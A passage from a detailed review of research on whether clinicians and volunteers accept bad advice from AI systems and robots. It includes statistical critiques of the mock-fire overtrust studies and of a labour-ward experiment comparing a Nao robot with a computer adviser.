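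Berger and colleagues avoid this by counting only the cases in which the person initially disagreed with the AI. They analysed ten datasets, four from doctors who examined skin or bowel images and the rest mostly from lay people. None involved a robot. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases, and in those cases they adopted its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% when it was wrong. Those averages give a d′ of only about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63, so these people were poor at telling right advice from wrong and leaned towards rejecting it. A d′ calculated this way cannot be compared with one calculated from all advice.

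In short experiments, a clinician may accept all or none of the advice, which makes z infinite. A standard correction adds half an acceptance to the count and one to the number of trials. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), for example, uses this correction. With it, a clinician who makes no mistakes on ten good and ten bad recommendations gets a d′ of 3.38. The same perfect record on a hundred of each gives 5.16, so very high scores partly reflect the length of the experiment.

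### How often the advice is bad

Experimenters who control the advice often make half of it bad so that they can estimate F. If only 5% were bad, a clinician who made 40 decisions would see about two bad recommendations, which is far too few. But a hospital would be unlikely to keep a system that was wrong half the time. The AI in Yi and colleagues' study was right on 95% of the main diagnoses.

The proportion of bad advice can reverse the verdict on who relies on it better. Suppose clinicians A and B each receive 1,000 recommendations.

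| | Good advice rejected | Bad advice accepted | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the advice is bad: A | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Half the advice is bad: B | 25 | 100 | 125 |
| 5% of the advice is bad: A | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| 5% of the advice is bad: B | 47.5 | 10 | 57.5 |

When the system is mostly reliable, B is the better user because she accepts advice readily, unless accepting bad advice does more than 9.5 times as much harm as rejecting good advice. On a labour ward, accepting bad advice might sometimes do that much harm, for instance if it left no bed for an urgent caesarean.

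This arithmetic assumes that clinicians behave the same way in both settings, which is doubtful. People have good reason to become suspicious when half the advice they get is bad, and they may stop checking it after a week of only good advice. An experiment in which half the advice is bad can compare a robot with a screen fairly if both give the same mixture, but it is a poor guide to how much bad advice nurses would accept on a real ward.

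### Many decisions from few people

Ten clinicians who make 100 decisions each produce 1,000 results, but these are not 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. A trusting clinician tends to accept throughout, and a sceptical one tends to reject. Statisticians call this clustering. If each person makes m decisions and the correlation between two decisions by the same person is ρ, the effective number of independent decisions is roughly

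total decisions / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Yi and colleagues had three ear professors make 100 assessments each. If ρ were 0.1, those 300 assessments would provide about as much evidence about such professors in general as 28 independent ones. Their analysis accounted for several people judging the same image, but not for the same person judging many images. Mixed models can account for both by giving each clinician and each case its own baseline. They cannot make up for having too few clinicians, which is why Jackson and colleagues left out studies with fewer than 30 participants. That rule accounted for 222 of the 715 papers they excluded after reading them in full.

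Small samples also make it easy to mistake a lack of evidence for evidence of no difference. In Yi and colleagues' study, professors' lead in accuracy over junior trainees shrank from 24.3 to 3.1 percentage points with AI support, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant (P = .17). But the 95% interval implied by the P value runs from about 1 point in the trainees' favour to 7 or 8 in the professors', so the professors may still have been clearly more accurate. Accounting for clustering would probably widen the interval.

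To show that two groups or two advisers are equivalent, researchers need to decide beforehand what difference would be too small to matter. If they choose 5 points, an equivalence test at the usual 5% level requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie between −5 and +5. The difference between professors and trainees would not pass this test. Berger and colleagues take a similar approach but use a stricter limit of 1 point. The comparison of robot and computer on the simulated labour ward, which found "no significant difference", would also have to pass an equivalence test before anyone could call the two equally safe.

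### Vignettes, simulations and real wards

Most of the evidence on clinicians comes from surveys and simulations rather than real patient care. Of the 45 studies Jackson and colleagues reviewed, 26 were surveys, 17 took place in simulated laboratory settings, and two took place in real clinical environments. Strong and colleagues used broader criteria, but only 11 of their 140 studies were designed to examine how a system was put into practice.

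Surveys usually use vignettes, short written cases or images that each call for a decision. They are cheap, reach many clinicians and let the researcher decide which advice is bad (in 12 of the 45 studies, the researchers scripted the AI's advice). But nobody interrupts the clinician, and a wrong answer has no consequences for her. A good simulation adds time pressure and lets one decision affect the next, as when an earlier choice fills the last triage bed. It also takes more of each clinician's time, so the number of participants tends to be small.

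Only a study on a working ward can show what clinicians do when they are tired, busy and responsible for real patients. But researchers cannot ethically plant bad advice there, so they have to wait for the system to make mistakes and find someone to identify them. They will also seldom have a record of the nurse's initial judgement, because a resource nurse doesn't normally write down her plan before she hears a suggestion.

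Nurses took part in only three of Jackson and colleagues' 45 studies, and 36 of the studies were about diagnosis. A diagnosis usually has one right answer, but a patient can often be assigned to any of several nurses. If a resource nurse rejects a good recommended assignment for an equally good one, a simple count of accepted and rejected advice will record an error she did not make.

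## How a robot's body and behaviour affect whether people follow it

A resource nurse might find bad advice harder to reject from a robot than from a screen. This concern comes from experiments in which people did odd or risky things because a robot told them to. Those experiments recruited students, university staff and online volunteers, not clinicians, and few compared a robot with a screen. They also measured different things, and liking a robot, trusting it and following its advice do not always go together.

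### Being in the same room

The embodiment hypothesis holds that a physical body measurably affects how people perceive a social interaction and how well they perform in it. A robot in the room could make advice harder to refuse because it can look at the nurse and point to the whiteboard, she cannot close it like a window on a screen, and ignoring it may feel rude. But a robot that advises on beds and staffing only has to talk, and *Embodiment in Socially Interactive Robots* (2019), a research review, notes that the benefit of a body is less obvious when a robot does not need to handle anything.

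*The Benefits of Interactions with Physically Present Robots over Video-Displayed Agents* (Bainbridge, Hart and Kim, 2011) reports an early test of presence in which a robot told people to throw books in the trash. According to *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, Robinette and Howard, 2018), participants were willing to do it when the robot was in the room, but not when it gave the instruction over video from another room. This comparison isolates presence better than most because the adviser was a robot in both cases. But obeying an odd order is different from judging advice, and participants may have assumed that the researchers did not need the books.

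*The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains* compared ways of giving people advice on puzzles. One hundred people each solved puzzles in one of five conditions: with no advice, with random advice from a robot, or with personalised advice from the robot's voice alone, a video of the robot, or the robot in the room. People learned more when the robot was in the room. The personalised advice was meant to help, so people gained by paying attention to it. Random advice was given in only one form, so the experiment could not show whether a robot's body also makes people follow poor advice.

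*The benefit of being physically present*, a survey of 33 experiments, also found that robots were generally more persuasive, and that people saw them more positively, when they were in the room than when they appeared on a screen. The survey compared the direction of the results but did not combine their sizes, so it does not show how much more persuasive a present robot is. Greater persuasiveness could simply shift response bias, so that people accept more advice, both good and bad.

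### A faulty robot in a mock fire

The best-known warning about trusting robots too much is Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016), *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the set-up. The researchers recruited 42 volunteers, most of them students, and did not tell them the study's real purpose. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", controlled by a hidden researcher, led each volunteer to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

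While the volunteer was in the conference room, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The volunteer opened the door and saw the robot, lit up in red, pointing with white arms to an exit at the back of the building. The doorway the volunteer had come in through was in another direction and was marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had just seen it perform badly. The researchers then tested other failures with small groups. In some runs, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and a researcher said it had broken down. In another test, a supposedly broken robot directed people to a dark room mostly blocked by furniture.

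| Run | People | Followed the robot | Waited beside it | Left by the marked exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main experiment | 26 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot pointed to a dark, blocked room | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Other follow-up runs | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| All runs | 42 | 37 | 2 | 3 |

The totals come from Robinette's interview with R&D World, and the dark-room figures come from Science Friday's *If A Robot Offers You A Cookie…*. The row for the other runs is the totals minus the dark-room figures. Wagner and colleagues later reported that 40 people followed the robot or waited, not 39, so one person's response is uncertain.

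Following the robot to the back exit was not clearly a mistake, because the hallway people had come through was full of smoke and the robot was pointing to a real exit. Only the dark-room run involved plainly bad advice. Two of the six people took it, and two more stood waiting for new instructions, which could also be deadly in a real fire. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that errors during the emergency itself were the only thing they found that stopped people from following the robot.

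The mock fire experiment also had no group that received the same directions without a robot. A loudspeaker or a flashing arrow might have worked just as well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people will follow a robot soon after it has made mistakes, but very little evidence that they do so because it has a body.

Wagner and colleagues consider several explanations for why participants followed the robot. Some participants said they did not feel in immediate danger, or attributed the risk to the experiment. Many did not notice the exit sign and looked almost entirely at the robot, so they may not have realised they had a choice. According to the Monitor, some may also have followed out of politeness. On a ward, these explanations would call for different remedies. A nurse who stops looking at the whiteboard because the robot holds her attention needs a reason to look back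 at it, but a nurse who follows the robot out of politeness already knows its advice is poor.

Other experiments have also found a high rate of following. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning in experiments with 112 people, and about 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit. A companion paper, *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023), describes one condition in detail. Twelve of 14 people followed the robot, but both exits were clearly marked, the researchers gave people no reason to prefer either, and the only disadvantage of following the robot was a longer walk.

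Other people can influence a person's decision more than the robot does. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports a simulation in which groups of people ran towards a different exit, and most participants followed the crowd. In another simulation, *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people were more likely to follow the robot against the crowd when it explained itself. A resource nurse works among colleagues with their own opinions, and an experiment with one person and one robot doesn't capture their influence.

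### Apparent competence

People have good reason to follow an adviser who seems competent, if that impression is accurate. Wagner and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues, which combined 11 articles on trust in robots and found that a robot's performance was the factor most strongly associated with trust. It is therefore surprising that the robot's mistakes made so little difference in the mock fire.

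In virtual mazes, people were much less likely to follow a robot after it had guided them badly. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) tested this in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*. In their two-round experiments, a robot guided people well or badly through one maze, and they then chose whether to use it in a second. Wagner and colleagues report that in a simulated emergency, where a player's character would die if the player was too slow, one failure cut the share of people who chose the robot by 50%. Participants' stated trust fell by about as much.

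The robot's physical presence may not explain why the results of the mock fire and the maze differed, because the two experiments also differed in urgency and in how people made the choice. Maze players decided in advance whether they wanted a guide, while people in the mock fire, which took place in a real building, met the robot in the hallway as they stepped into the smoke. The main mock-fire experiment also had only 13 people in each group. That is enough to rule out a 50% drop in following, but if one person in eight would normally refuse to follow a robot that had made mistakes, a group of 13 would contain no refusals about one time in six.

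### Human-like form and voice

*Overtrusting robots*, an article proposing research on the problem, argues that human-like robots invite a different kind of trust than, say, a robot arm in a car factory does. A nurse might treat a robot with a face as a colleague and feel that she owes it a reason for saying no.

Pusceddu, Abbo and colleagues (2025), in *If They Disagree, Will You Conform?*, seated 17 students and researchers at Ghent University between two Furhats, the robots with projected faces that the Dutch hospital also used. In each of 21 trials, the participant chose which of two keywords better described a set of images. The robots then gave their answers aloud, and the participant could switch to the other keyword. When both robots disagreed with the participant, participants changed their answers 23% of the time, or in 15 of 66 trials. When only one robot disagreed, participants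 changed their answers in about 4 of 204 trials.

The experiment does not show that a single robot has almost no influence, because whenever one robot disagreed with the participant, the other took the participant's side. A nurse alone with a robot would have no such ally. The researchers had also chosen images that suited both keywords, so nobody could accept a wrong answer. No comparison group saw the same answers as text, so the effect of the faces is unknown. Earlier experiments on conformity, or changing one's answer to match others, had mixed results. Pusceddu and colleagues cite two in which people conformed to a group of robots and two in which they did not.

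A robot can also influence people without looking human. In *A Matter of Height*, Faber, Grishko and colleagues (2025) used a wheeled service table with no face or voice. They told 44 students that the experiment was over, and then the table rolled in carrying a tablet with a request to answer 300 more questions voluntarily. The table was 95 cm tall for half the students and 132 cm tall for the other half. Similar numbers picked up the tablet in each group (17 and 15 of 22), but students answered an average of 132.9 questions with the short table and 80.6 with the tall one.

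Taller people tend to be more persuasive, so this result is the opposite of what we would expect from a person. It is also borderline (p = 0.05), and the robot asked the students for a favour rather than giving them advice to judge. Still, designers cannot assume that people respond to a robot's features as they would to a person's. For instance, making a ward robot smaller so that it seems less authoritative might make nurses more willing to comply with it.

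The evidence on voice is weaker, because none of these experiments varied how human the voice sounded while keeping the rest of the robot the same.

### Attention to the user

An attentive robot might seem to care about the user's goals, or to be more sophisticated than it is. *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (Manor, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides some of the most direct evidence that a robot's manner can lead people to accept bad advice. Eighty students each worked with a robotic dog, which a hidden researcher controlled. They took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes whose symbols they needed to crack a code.

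The dog was either good at the search or so bad at it that it found only one useful cube. It was also either attentive or inattentive. The attentive dog followed the student, did a "happy dance" when she found a useful cube and hung its head when she did not. The inattentive dog kept its distance and ignored her results.

Each student then solved nine visual puzzles by choosing the missing shape from four options. Before answering, the student had to wait for the dog to recommend an option by standing beside it. The dog recommended the wrong answer for five of the puzzles. The researchers had told the students that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes.

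Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with the attentive dog chose its wrong answers more often than those with the inattentive one (p = 0.05). Among students whose dog had searched well, attentiveness made no clear difference. Stated trust showed the same pattern more strongly. In interviews, 68% of students whose dog was attentive but had searched badly expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30% of those whose dog was inattentive and had searched badly. Some sympathised with the dog's errors, and one said, "I also do not get it right all the time."

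Manor and colleagues counted a student as following the dog whenever she chose the wrong answer the dog had suggested. Some students would have made that mistake alone, but no group did the puzzles without advice to show how many. They also did not report how often students accepted the dog's good advice, so the dog's attentiveness may just have made students readier to agree with everything it suggested. Every student worked with a physical dog, so the results concern its behaviour and not the effect of having a body.

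A friendlier manner had no clear effect in a medical scenario. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 online participants a video of a Furhat robot acting as a family's healthcare assistant and had them imagine being the user. The robot says it is 4 p.m. and time for the user's medication, but the user remembers it being due at 5 p.m. The robot's time was chosen by 113 participants and the remembered time by 53, while ten gave another answer.

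In half the videos, the robot greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations, showed empathy and gestured as it spoke. Among participants who chose one of the two times, 74% followed this sociable robot and 62% followed the plainer one. The difference was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to be conclusive, since the 95% interval runs from about 3 points in favour of the plainer robot to 26 points in favour of the sociable one. Stated trust did not differ significantly either. Perhaps sociable behaviour matters less to people who only watch it on video.

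Wang and colleagues interpret the general preference for the robot's time as a tendency towards overtrust. The results do not establish this, because the video never shows who was right. A device that stores a medication schedule may well be more reliable than a person's memory, and participants had no memory of their own to consult. People might also have deferred to a phone reminder, but the study did not test this.

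Participants' explanations for the conflict affected whether they followed the robot more than the robot's manner did. Of those who thought the user had misremembered, 87% followed the robot, compared with 46% of those who blamed a fault in the robot and 34% of those who suspected someone had changed its information. Most people in the last group were suitably cautious, but 12 of the 35 would still have taken medicine at a time they thought somebody else had entered.

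### When liking, trust and following come apart

In Pusceddu and colleagues' experiment, one robot related images to human experience, while the other described only how the images looked. Participants rated the first robot as more loyal and looked at it longer while it spoke, but they were no more likely to adopt its answers. A hospital that chooses the robot its staff like best may therefore not get the one that influences them most.

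People also follow robots they don't trust. In a version of the virtual maze that paid a bonus of up to $1 for a quick exit, many players said they had lost trust in a bad guide but used it again because they thought it was better than no guide. Wagner and colleagues also describe an experiment by another team in which a robot outside a locked university dormitory asked people to let it in. Fifteen people identified it as a possible bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway.

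Following a robot can lead people to say they trust it. After the mock fire, 81% of participants said that following the robot meant they trusted it. Wagner and colleagues suspect that participants inferred this trust from what they had just done. If nurses do the same, a trust questionnaire at the end of a shift will partly measure how often they agreed with the robot.

### From volunteers to clinicians

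These findings would apply to a resource nurse only if the robot could still influence someone who knows the job. Volunteers in the mock fire were following a guide through a building, and students with the robotic dog faced unfamiliar puzzles. An experienced resource nurse knows her ward and, if she has time, can check a suggestion against the whiteboard, which should help her reject bad advice.

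Volunteers in experiments also have less responsibility than nurses. A volunteer can reasonably assume that researchers will not let anyone come to harm, and may follow a strange instruction because it seems to be part of the experiment. A nurse is responsible for real patients, so she has more reason to object, but she might assume that her hospital would not have installed a robot that gave bad advice.

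The effect might also wear off. Most of these participants met the robot once, in a session designed to surprise them. A nurse might work beside the same robot for months and come to ignore its gestures.

Even if all this held, a hospital choosing between a robot and a screen would still need to know whether the robot's body adds anything when clinicians make decisions in their own field. Gombolay and colleagues tested this with nurses and doctors on the simulated labour ward.

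## The labour-ward experiment with nurses and doctors

Gombolay, Yang and colleagues (2016), in *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care*, tested whether nurses and doctors accept more bad advice from a robot than from a computer. Seventeen clinicians took part. The researchers later added seven more and analysed all 24 together in a 2018 paper, which therefore extends the first experiment rather than replicating it. In both papers, they concluded that clinicians made about as many errors with the robot as with the computer, and that the robot seemed to help when the quality of the advice changed. The data are consistent with the first conclusion but don't rule out a difference large enough to matter on a ward. They provide very little support for the second conclusion.

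### Four turns as resource nurse

Gombolay and colleagues recruited the doctors and registered nurses by email and word of mouth. Twenty-three were women and one was a man, roughly the gender ratio of the obstetrics department the researchers worked with. Each participant watched an eight-minute tutorial and then ran the simulated ward as its resource nurse four times. Each trial took ten minutes and simulated four hours on the ward.

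In each trial, the participant received eight or nine suggestions about which nurse should care for a patient or which room the patient should have. The adviser was the Nao robot in two trials and the computer in the other two. The robot stayed in one place and gestured as it spoke. Both advisers used the same synthetic male voice, and the words also appeared in a box on the screen. The accept and reject buttons did not work until the voice had finished.

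The robot's body and gestures were the only planned difference between the two advisers. This makes the experiment a better test of embodiment than a comparison between a talking robot and silent text would be. But it is less like the choice a hospital would face, since ward software would more likely show its advice without speaking. Because the words and buttons were on the screen in every trial, participants could also read the advice and ignore the robot, which may have weakened any effect of its presence.

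Good advice was the trained program's normal recommendation. For bad advice, the researchers alternated at random between two methods. The first chose the lowest-ranked assignment, which was usually impossible, such as moving a patient into an occupied room. The second chose the lowest-ranked assignment that was possible, such as giving a new patient to a nurse who already had patients. Participants did not know which kind of advice they were getting.

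### How much bad advice they accepted

The counts below come from Gombolay and colleagues, and the values of d′ (sensitivity) and c (response bias) follow from them.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 188 of 208 (90.4%) | 26 of 204 (12.7%) | 2.44 | −0.08 |
| Computer | 176 of 203 (86.7%) | 21 of 214 (9.8%) | 2.40 | +0.09 |

Participants told good advice from bad about equally well whether it came from the robot or the computer. They made 46 errors in 412 decisions with the robot and 48 in 417 with the computer, or just over 11% each. They accepted slightly more of the robot's advice, both good and bad, as they would if its presence shifted their response bias, but the difference in measured bias (c) could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.13).

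The researchers' own tests found no significant difference between the robot and the computer in how often participants accepted bad advice (p = 0.343) or rejected good advice (p = 0.241). These results are correct, but they do not rule out a difference. Participants accepted 2.9 percentage points more bad advice from the robot, with a 95% interval from 3 points less to 9 points more. They accepted 9.8% of the computer's bad advice, so an increase of 9 points would nearly double the rate.

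An experiment of this size had only about a 75% chance of detecting even a 9-point increase. Researchers would need about 1,770 pieces of bad advice from each adviser to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 13%. That would take about 200 clinicians if each received as much bad advice as in these trials.

These calculations, like the researchers' tests, treat 829 decisions by 24 people as independent. This matters less because everyone used both advisers, so differences in people's general tendency to trust largely cancel out. However, people may also differ in how they react to robots in particular, and the tests don't account for that.

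The overall error rates also combine two different tasks. Participants could spot a move into an occupied room by glancing at the board, but they had to think about the rest of the shift to spot a workable but poor assignment. The researchers do not report errors separately for the two kinds of bad advice. If half of the bad advice was impossible and participants rejected all of it, they would have accepted about 25% of the robot's workable bad advice and 20% of the computer's, twice the overall rates. A hospital could screen out impossible suggestions automatically, so these higher rates might be a better guide to how often its nurses would accept bad advice.

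In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a mostly nursing sample accepted half of the plausible but incorrect recommendations from an AI without a body. The tasks were too different to compare directly, but this much higher rate is a reason not to treat 10% or 13% as normal for clinicians.

### Whether the robot and the computer were equivalent

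Gombolay and colleagues also ran an equivalence test. They report that the two advisers were equivalent in "Type I" errors, but they do not report equivalence for "Type II" errors. The meaning of this result is unclear because the paper is inconsistent about which error is which.

The researchers define a Type I error as accepting bad advice, but their table of error rates uses the term for rejecting good advice, and the accompanying text uses both definitions in the same paragraph. If the equivalence test follows the table's labels, the researchers showed equivalence for rejecting good advice but not for accepting bad advice, which is the error that worries people about robots.

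The counts suggest that the test probably follows the definition instead. The 90% interval for the difference reaches 8.0 points from zero for accepting bad advice and 8.9 points for rejecting good advice. If the researchers used the same limit for both errors and it lay between those two numbers, only accepting bad advice could pass.

This makes the claim defensible but less impressive. The researchers do not state their limit for equivalence, and a limit of 8 or 9 percentage points is very generous. Under that limit, the robot would count as equivalent to the computer even if clinicians accepted 18% of the robot's bad advice and 10% of the computer's, though few hospitals would call those two systems equally safe.

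### Errors fell as participants got to know the adviser

All the advice within a trial was of the same quality. Each participant had two trials of good advice followed by two of bad, or the reverse, and used the robot for one trial in each pair and the computer for the other. A participant who noticed several minutes of bad advice could therefore reject the rest of the trial's advice without much thought. The counts for each trial suggest that participants did something like this.

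| | Bad advice accepted, robot | Bad advice accepted, computer | Good advice rejected, robot | Good advice rejected, computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 9 of 51 | 5 of 48 | 8 of 54 | 7 of 43 |
| Trial 2 | 5 of 52 | 4 of 60 | 2 of 51 | 7 of 57 |
| Trial 3 (quality has just changed) | 7 of 49 | 9 of 51 | 7 of 56 | 9 of 50 |
| Trial 4 | 5 of 52 | 3 of 55 | 3 of 47 | 4 of 53 |

With both advisers and both kinds of error combined, participants made errors in 15% of decisions in trials 1 and 3, when each quality of advice was new to them, and in 8% in trials 2 and 4. Practice with the simulation cannot explain the whole pattern, because errors rose again in trial 3. Participants seem to have judged the adviser's current state as well as each suggestion.

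On a real ward, a system that is usually right would make occasional mistakes among its good suggestions, so nurses would not see a run of bad advice and become wary. The same clinicians would therefore probably achieve a d′ below 2.4 if good and bad advice were mixed.

Trial 1 is the closest match to the experiments with volunteers, most of whom met a robot only once. Participants who began with bad advice accepted 18% of it from the robot and 10% from the computer, as people who warn about overtrust would expect. But each figure comes from only about six people. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 percentage points lower with the robot to 21 points higher, and in trial 3 participants accepted slightly more bad advice from the computer. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether a robot has a special effect at a first meeting.

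### The claimed benefit when the advice changed

Gombolay and colleagues argue that the robot improved performance after the quality of the advice changed. Their main evidence comes from people whose advice changed from good to bad. In trial 3, these people accepted 17.6% of the computer's bad advice, while those who received bad advice in trial 2 accepted 6.7%. The researchers call this increase significant (z = 1.793, p = 0.036). For the robot, they report a non-significant increase from 9.6% to 16.0%, although their own count of 7 out of 49 gives 14.3% rather than 16.0%.

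The p value of 0.036 is one-sided, so it counts only the chance of an increase. A two-sided test, which the researchers used for their main comparisons, gives about 0.07. Even that is too favourable, because the two percentages come from different groups of about six people each. Anyone who received bad advice in trial 2 received good advice in trial 3, so the increase is not a change in anyone's behaviour. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of just 0.1, p would rise to about 0.18.

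The groups also differed in experience, because people who received bad advice in trial 2 had already had a full trial of it, while those who received it in trial 3 had not. Errors fell in the second trial of each kind anyway, so the increase may have nothing to do with the earlier good advice. A fairer comparison is with people who received bad advice in trial 1, although they were new to the simulation as well as to bad advice. Across both advisers, participants accepted 14 of 99 bad suggestions in trial 1 and 16 of 100 in trial 3, so earlier good advice seems to have made hardly any difference.

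To show that the robot protected people from the change, the researchers would also have to show that errors rose less with the robot than with the computer. Instead, they tested each increase separately and found only one significant. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* explains that a p value below 0.05 in one group and above it in another does not show that the groups differ. The mistake is common, and only 29% of the papers in that analysis that needed a direct comparison of two effects had one.

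Acceptance of bad advice rose by 11.0 percentage points with the computer and by 4.7 with the robot. The 95% interval for the difference, calculated from the counts, runs from an increase 24 points smaller with the robot to one 11 points larger. After the change, participants accepted nine bad suggestions from the computer and seven from the robot, out of about 50 each.

The researchers also report two contrast tests that look much stronger, each with p = 0.002. These tests check whether the error rate with the computer after the change was higher than the other three rates (with the computer before the change, and with the robot before and after). It could be higher even if errors rose equally with both advisers, provided the rate with the computer was higher to begin with. The tests also use averages of each person's error rate. A simple test of the same contrasts on the combined counts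 gives p values of about 0.14 for accepting bad advice and 0.11 for rejecting good advice.

Whether the robot showed its supposed benefit over the computer when people moved from bad advice to good depends on how the results are calculated. Averaged across participants, rejection of good advice rose less with the robot (8.8 points) than with the computer (12.0 points). In the combined counts, it rose more with the robot (8.6 points) than with the computer (5.7 points).

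Gombolay and colleagues say that the seven extra participants strengthened the evidence for this benefit. But the 2016 paper had already reported the benefit, and 17 of the 24 people in the larger sample were the same participants whose results had suggested it. Testing again after adding people makes a significant result more likely to occur by chance, unless the researchers planned for this in advance, and they report no such plan.

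### Trust and attitudes towards the robot

After each trial, participants filled in the Trust in Automation Scale and answered questions about the adviser's personality and presence. Average trust was 5.17 out of 7 after good advice and 3.22 after bad advice, so participants noticed the difference. Average trust was 4.22 for the robot and 4.16 for the computer. The reported p-value for this comparison is 0.707, although the test statistic implies about 0.79. Neither value is close to significant.

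They also found that trust in the two advisers was equivalent to within one point. That limit is again generous, at about half the gap between good and bad advice, but the observed difference was only 0.06, which makes this result easier to believe.

The researchers had predicted that participants would trust the robot more than the computer and have more favourable general attitudes towards it. They consider the prediction supported, but the results support only the part about general attitudes. Of the 37 questions, participants answered seven significantly more favourably for the robot and none more favourably for the computer. For example, they found the robot closer, more sociable and more like a social being, and could more easily imagine it as a friend.

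With 37 tests, about two would be significant by chance even if the advisers were identical. *How to Use and Report on p-values* recommends correcting for this, and the simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Only one of the seven results remains significant after this correction: participants thought people would find the robot more interesting to use. The correction is strict, though, and seven results in the same direction probably reflect some real warmth toward the robot, but none of the seven questions was about the quality of the advice.

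On three questions from the trust scale, ratings of the robot also varied less with the quality of its advice. These questions covered whether the system is deceptive, whether the participant is suspicious of it, and whether it provides security. Gombolay and colleagues consider this tolerance useful because any robot will sometimes give poor advice.

But calibrated trust should fall when the advice is bad, so a smaller fall may just mean poorer calibration. That is the more natural reading here, because every suggestion in a bad trial was bad and some were impossible, which left participants no good advice in that trial to weigh against the mistakes. However, the evidence for any effect is weak. The three p values were 0.046 or 0.047, again out of 37 questions, and participants still rejected 87% of the robot's bad advice.

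Participants took an average of 2.27 seconds to respond with the robot and 2.14 with the computer. This 6% difference (the paper gives 19%) was far from significant. They took slightly longer to respond to bad advice than to good, 2.35 seconds against 2.05, but this difference was not significant either (p = 0.077). These times do not measure how long participants spent thinking, because the clock started when the voice stopped, and by then they had already heard the advice and could have read it.

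### Whether expertise protected the clinicians

Gombolay and colleagues suggest that experts may be less susceptible to a robot's influence than the volunteers in earlier experiments. This is plausible, but every participant was a clinician. To show that expertise made the difference, the experiment would have needed a second group, without clinical training, that accepted more bad advice from the robot than from the computer.

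The labour-ward researchers cite an experiment by Pak and colleagues as evidence that experienced users resist human-like advisers. However, they describe it as comparing younger and older adults answering questions about diabetes. The older adults' trust did not depend on how human the adviser seemed, but these adults were not necessarily experts.

Some participants may not have been experts in this task. Doctors know the ward's patients and procedures, but they do not normally assign its nurses. The researchers do not report separate results for nurses and doctors, or say how many participants had worked as a resource nurse.

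Several features of the experiment could have made the robot less influential with anyone, including students. It was small and stayed in place, whereas the robot in the mock fire had led people through the building. The researchers call for tests with mobile robots. Everything the labour-ward robot said was also on the screen, and some of its bad advice was impossible to follow.

Aldebaran Robotics, which makes the Nao, paid for part of the research, along with the US National Science Foundation and the CRICO Harvard Risk Management Foundation. The funding is a reason to be careful with the researchers' more favourable interpretations, but not to doubt their counts, which they published in enough detail for others to check their claims. Public accounts went further than the researchers did, including MIT News' *Robot helps nurses schedule tasks on labor floor*, which presented the 90% rejection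 of bad advice as proof that the system could distinguish good recommendations from bad. The researchers had made that advice bad on purpose, and the clinicians, not the system, recognised it as bad.

### The lack of a replication

No other team seems to have repeated the experiment with clinicians. Müller, Islertas and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing trust in healthcare robotics*, searched three databases for studies from 2015 to 2025 that measured medical staff's trust in a robot they had used. Only three studies met their criteria. One was the 17-person version of this experiment, which was the only one of the three to compare a robot's advice with a computer's.

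As Müller and colleagues describe them, the other two studies examined how much staff trusted a robot, and neither compared their responses to good and bad advice. Staff at an Estonian nursing-care clinic used a mobile robot for two weeks. The share who considered it trustworthy rose from 55% to 60%, but 20 people answered before the trial and five afterwards, so the 60% is three people. In France, 30 healthcare workers met a robot that a hidden person controlled. They trusted it more when the researchers introduced it as a character instead of a machine, and when its face was more expressive.

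Some related work falls outside the review. Šafran, Smrke and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility of a computerized clinical decision support system*, had a robot deliver decision support during hospital grand rounds, where doctors discuss patients' care. This is probably the closest later study to the labour-ward experiment, but it aimed to find out whether the arrangement was feasible, usable and acceptable to staff. *Help or Hindrance* (2025) includes a pilot study of a robotic crash cart (a trolley of emergency supplies) that reminded people of tasks and told them where to find equipment. A person operated the robot, and four of the participants were practising healthcare workers. The pilot compared speech, lights and sounds as ways for the robot to communicate, so it cannot show whether the same advice would have worked as well without a robot.

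## How clinicians respond to wrong advice from AI on a screen

Clinicians on the simulated labour ward accepted about 10% of the computer's bad advice and 13% of the robot's. Most research on clinicians and AI advice involves no robot, so it shows how wrong advice affects clinicians without the influence of a robot's physical presence. In this research, the effect of wrong advice can be much larger than it was on the labour ward.

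In Strong and colleagues' review, 76 of the 87 studies that compared clinicians with and without AI reported better results with it. These results average over cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong, so a system that is usually right can improve the average while making clinicians much worse on the cases it gets wrong. Most of the experiments described next used written cases, stored images or old patient records, so no patient's care depended on the answers.

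### Nurses misled about which patients were in danger

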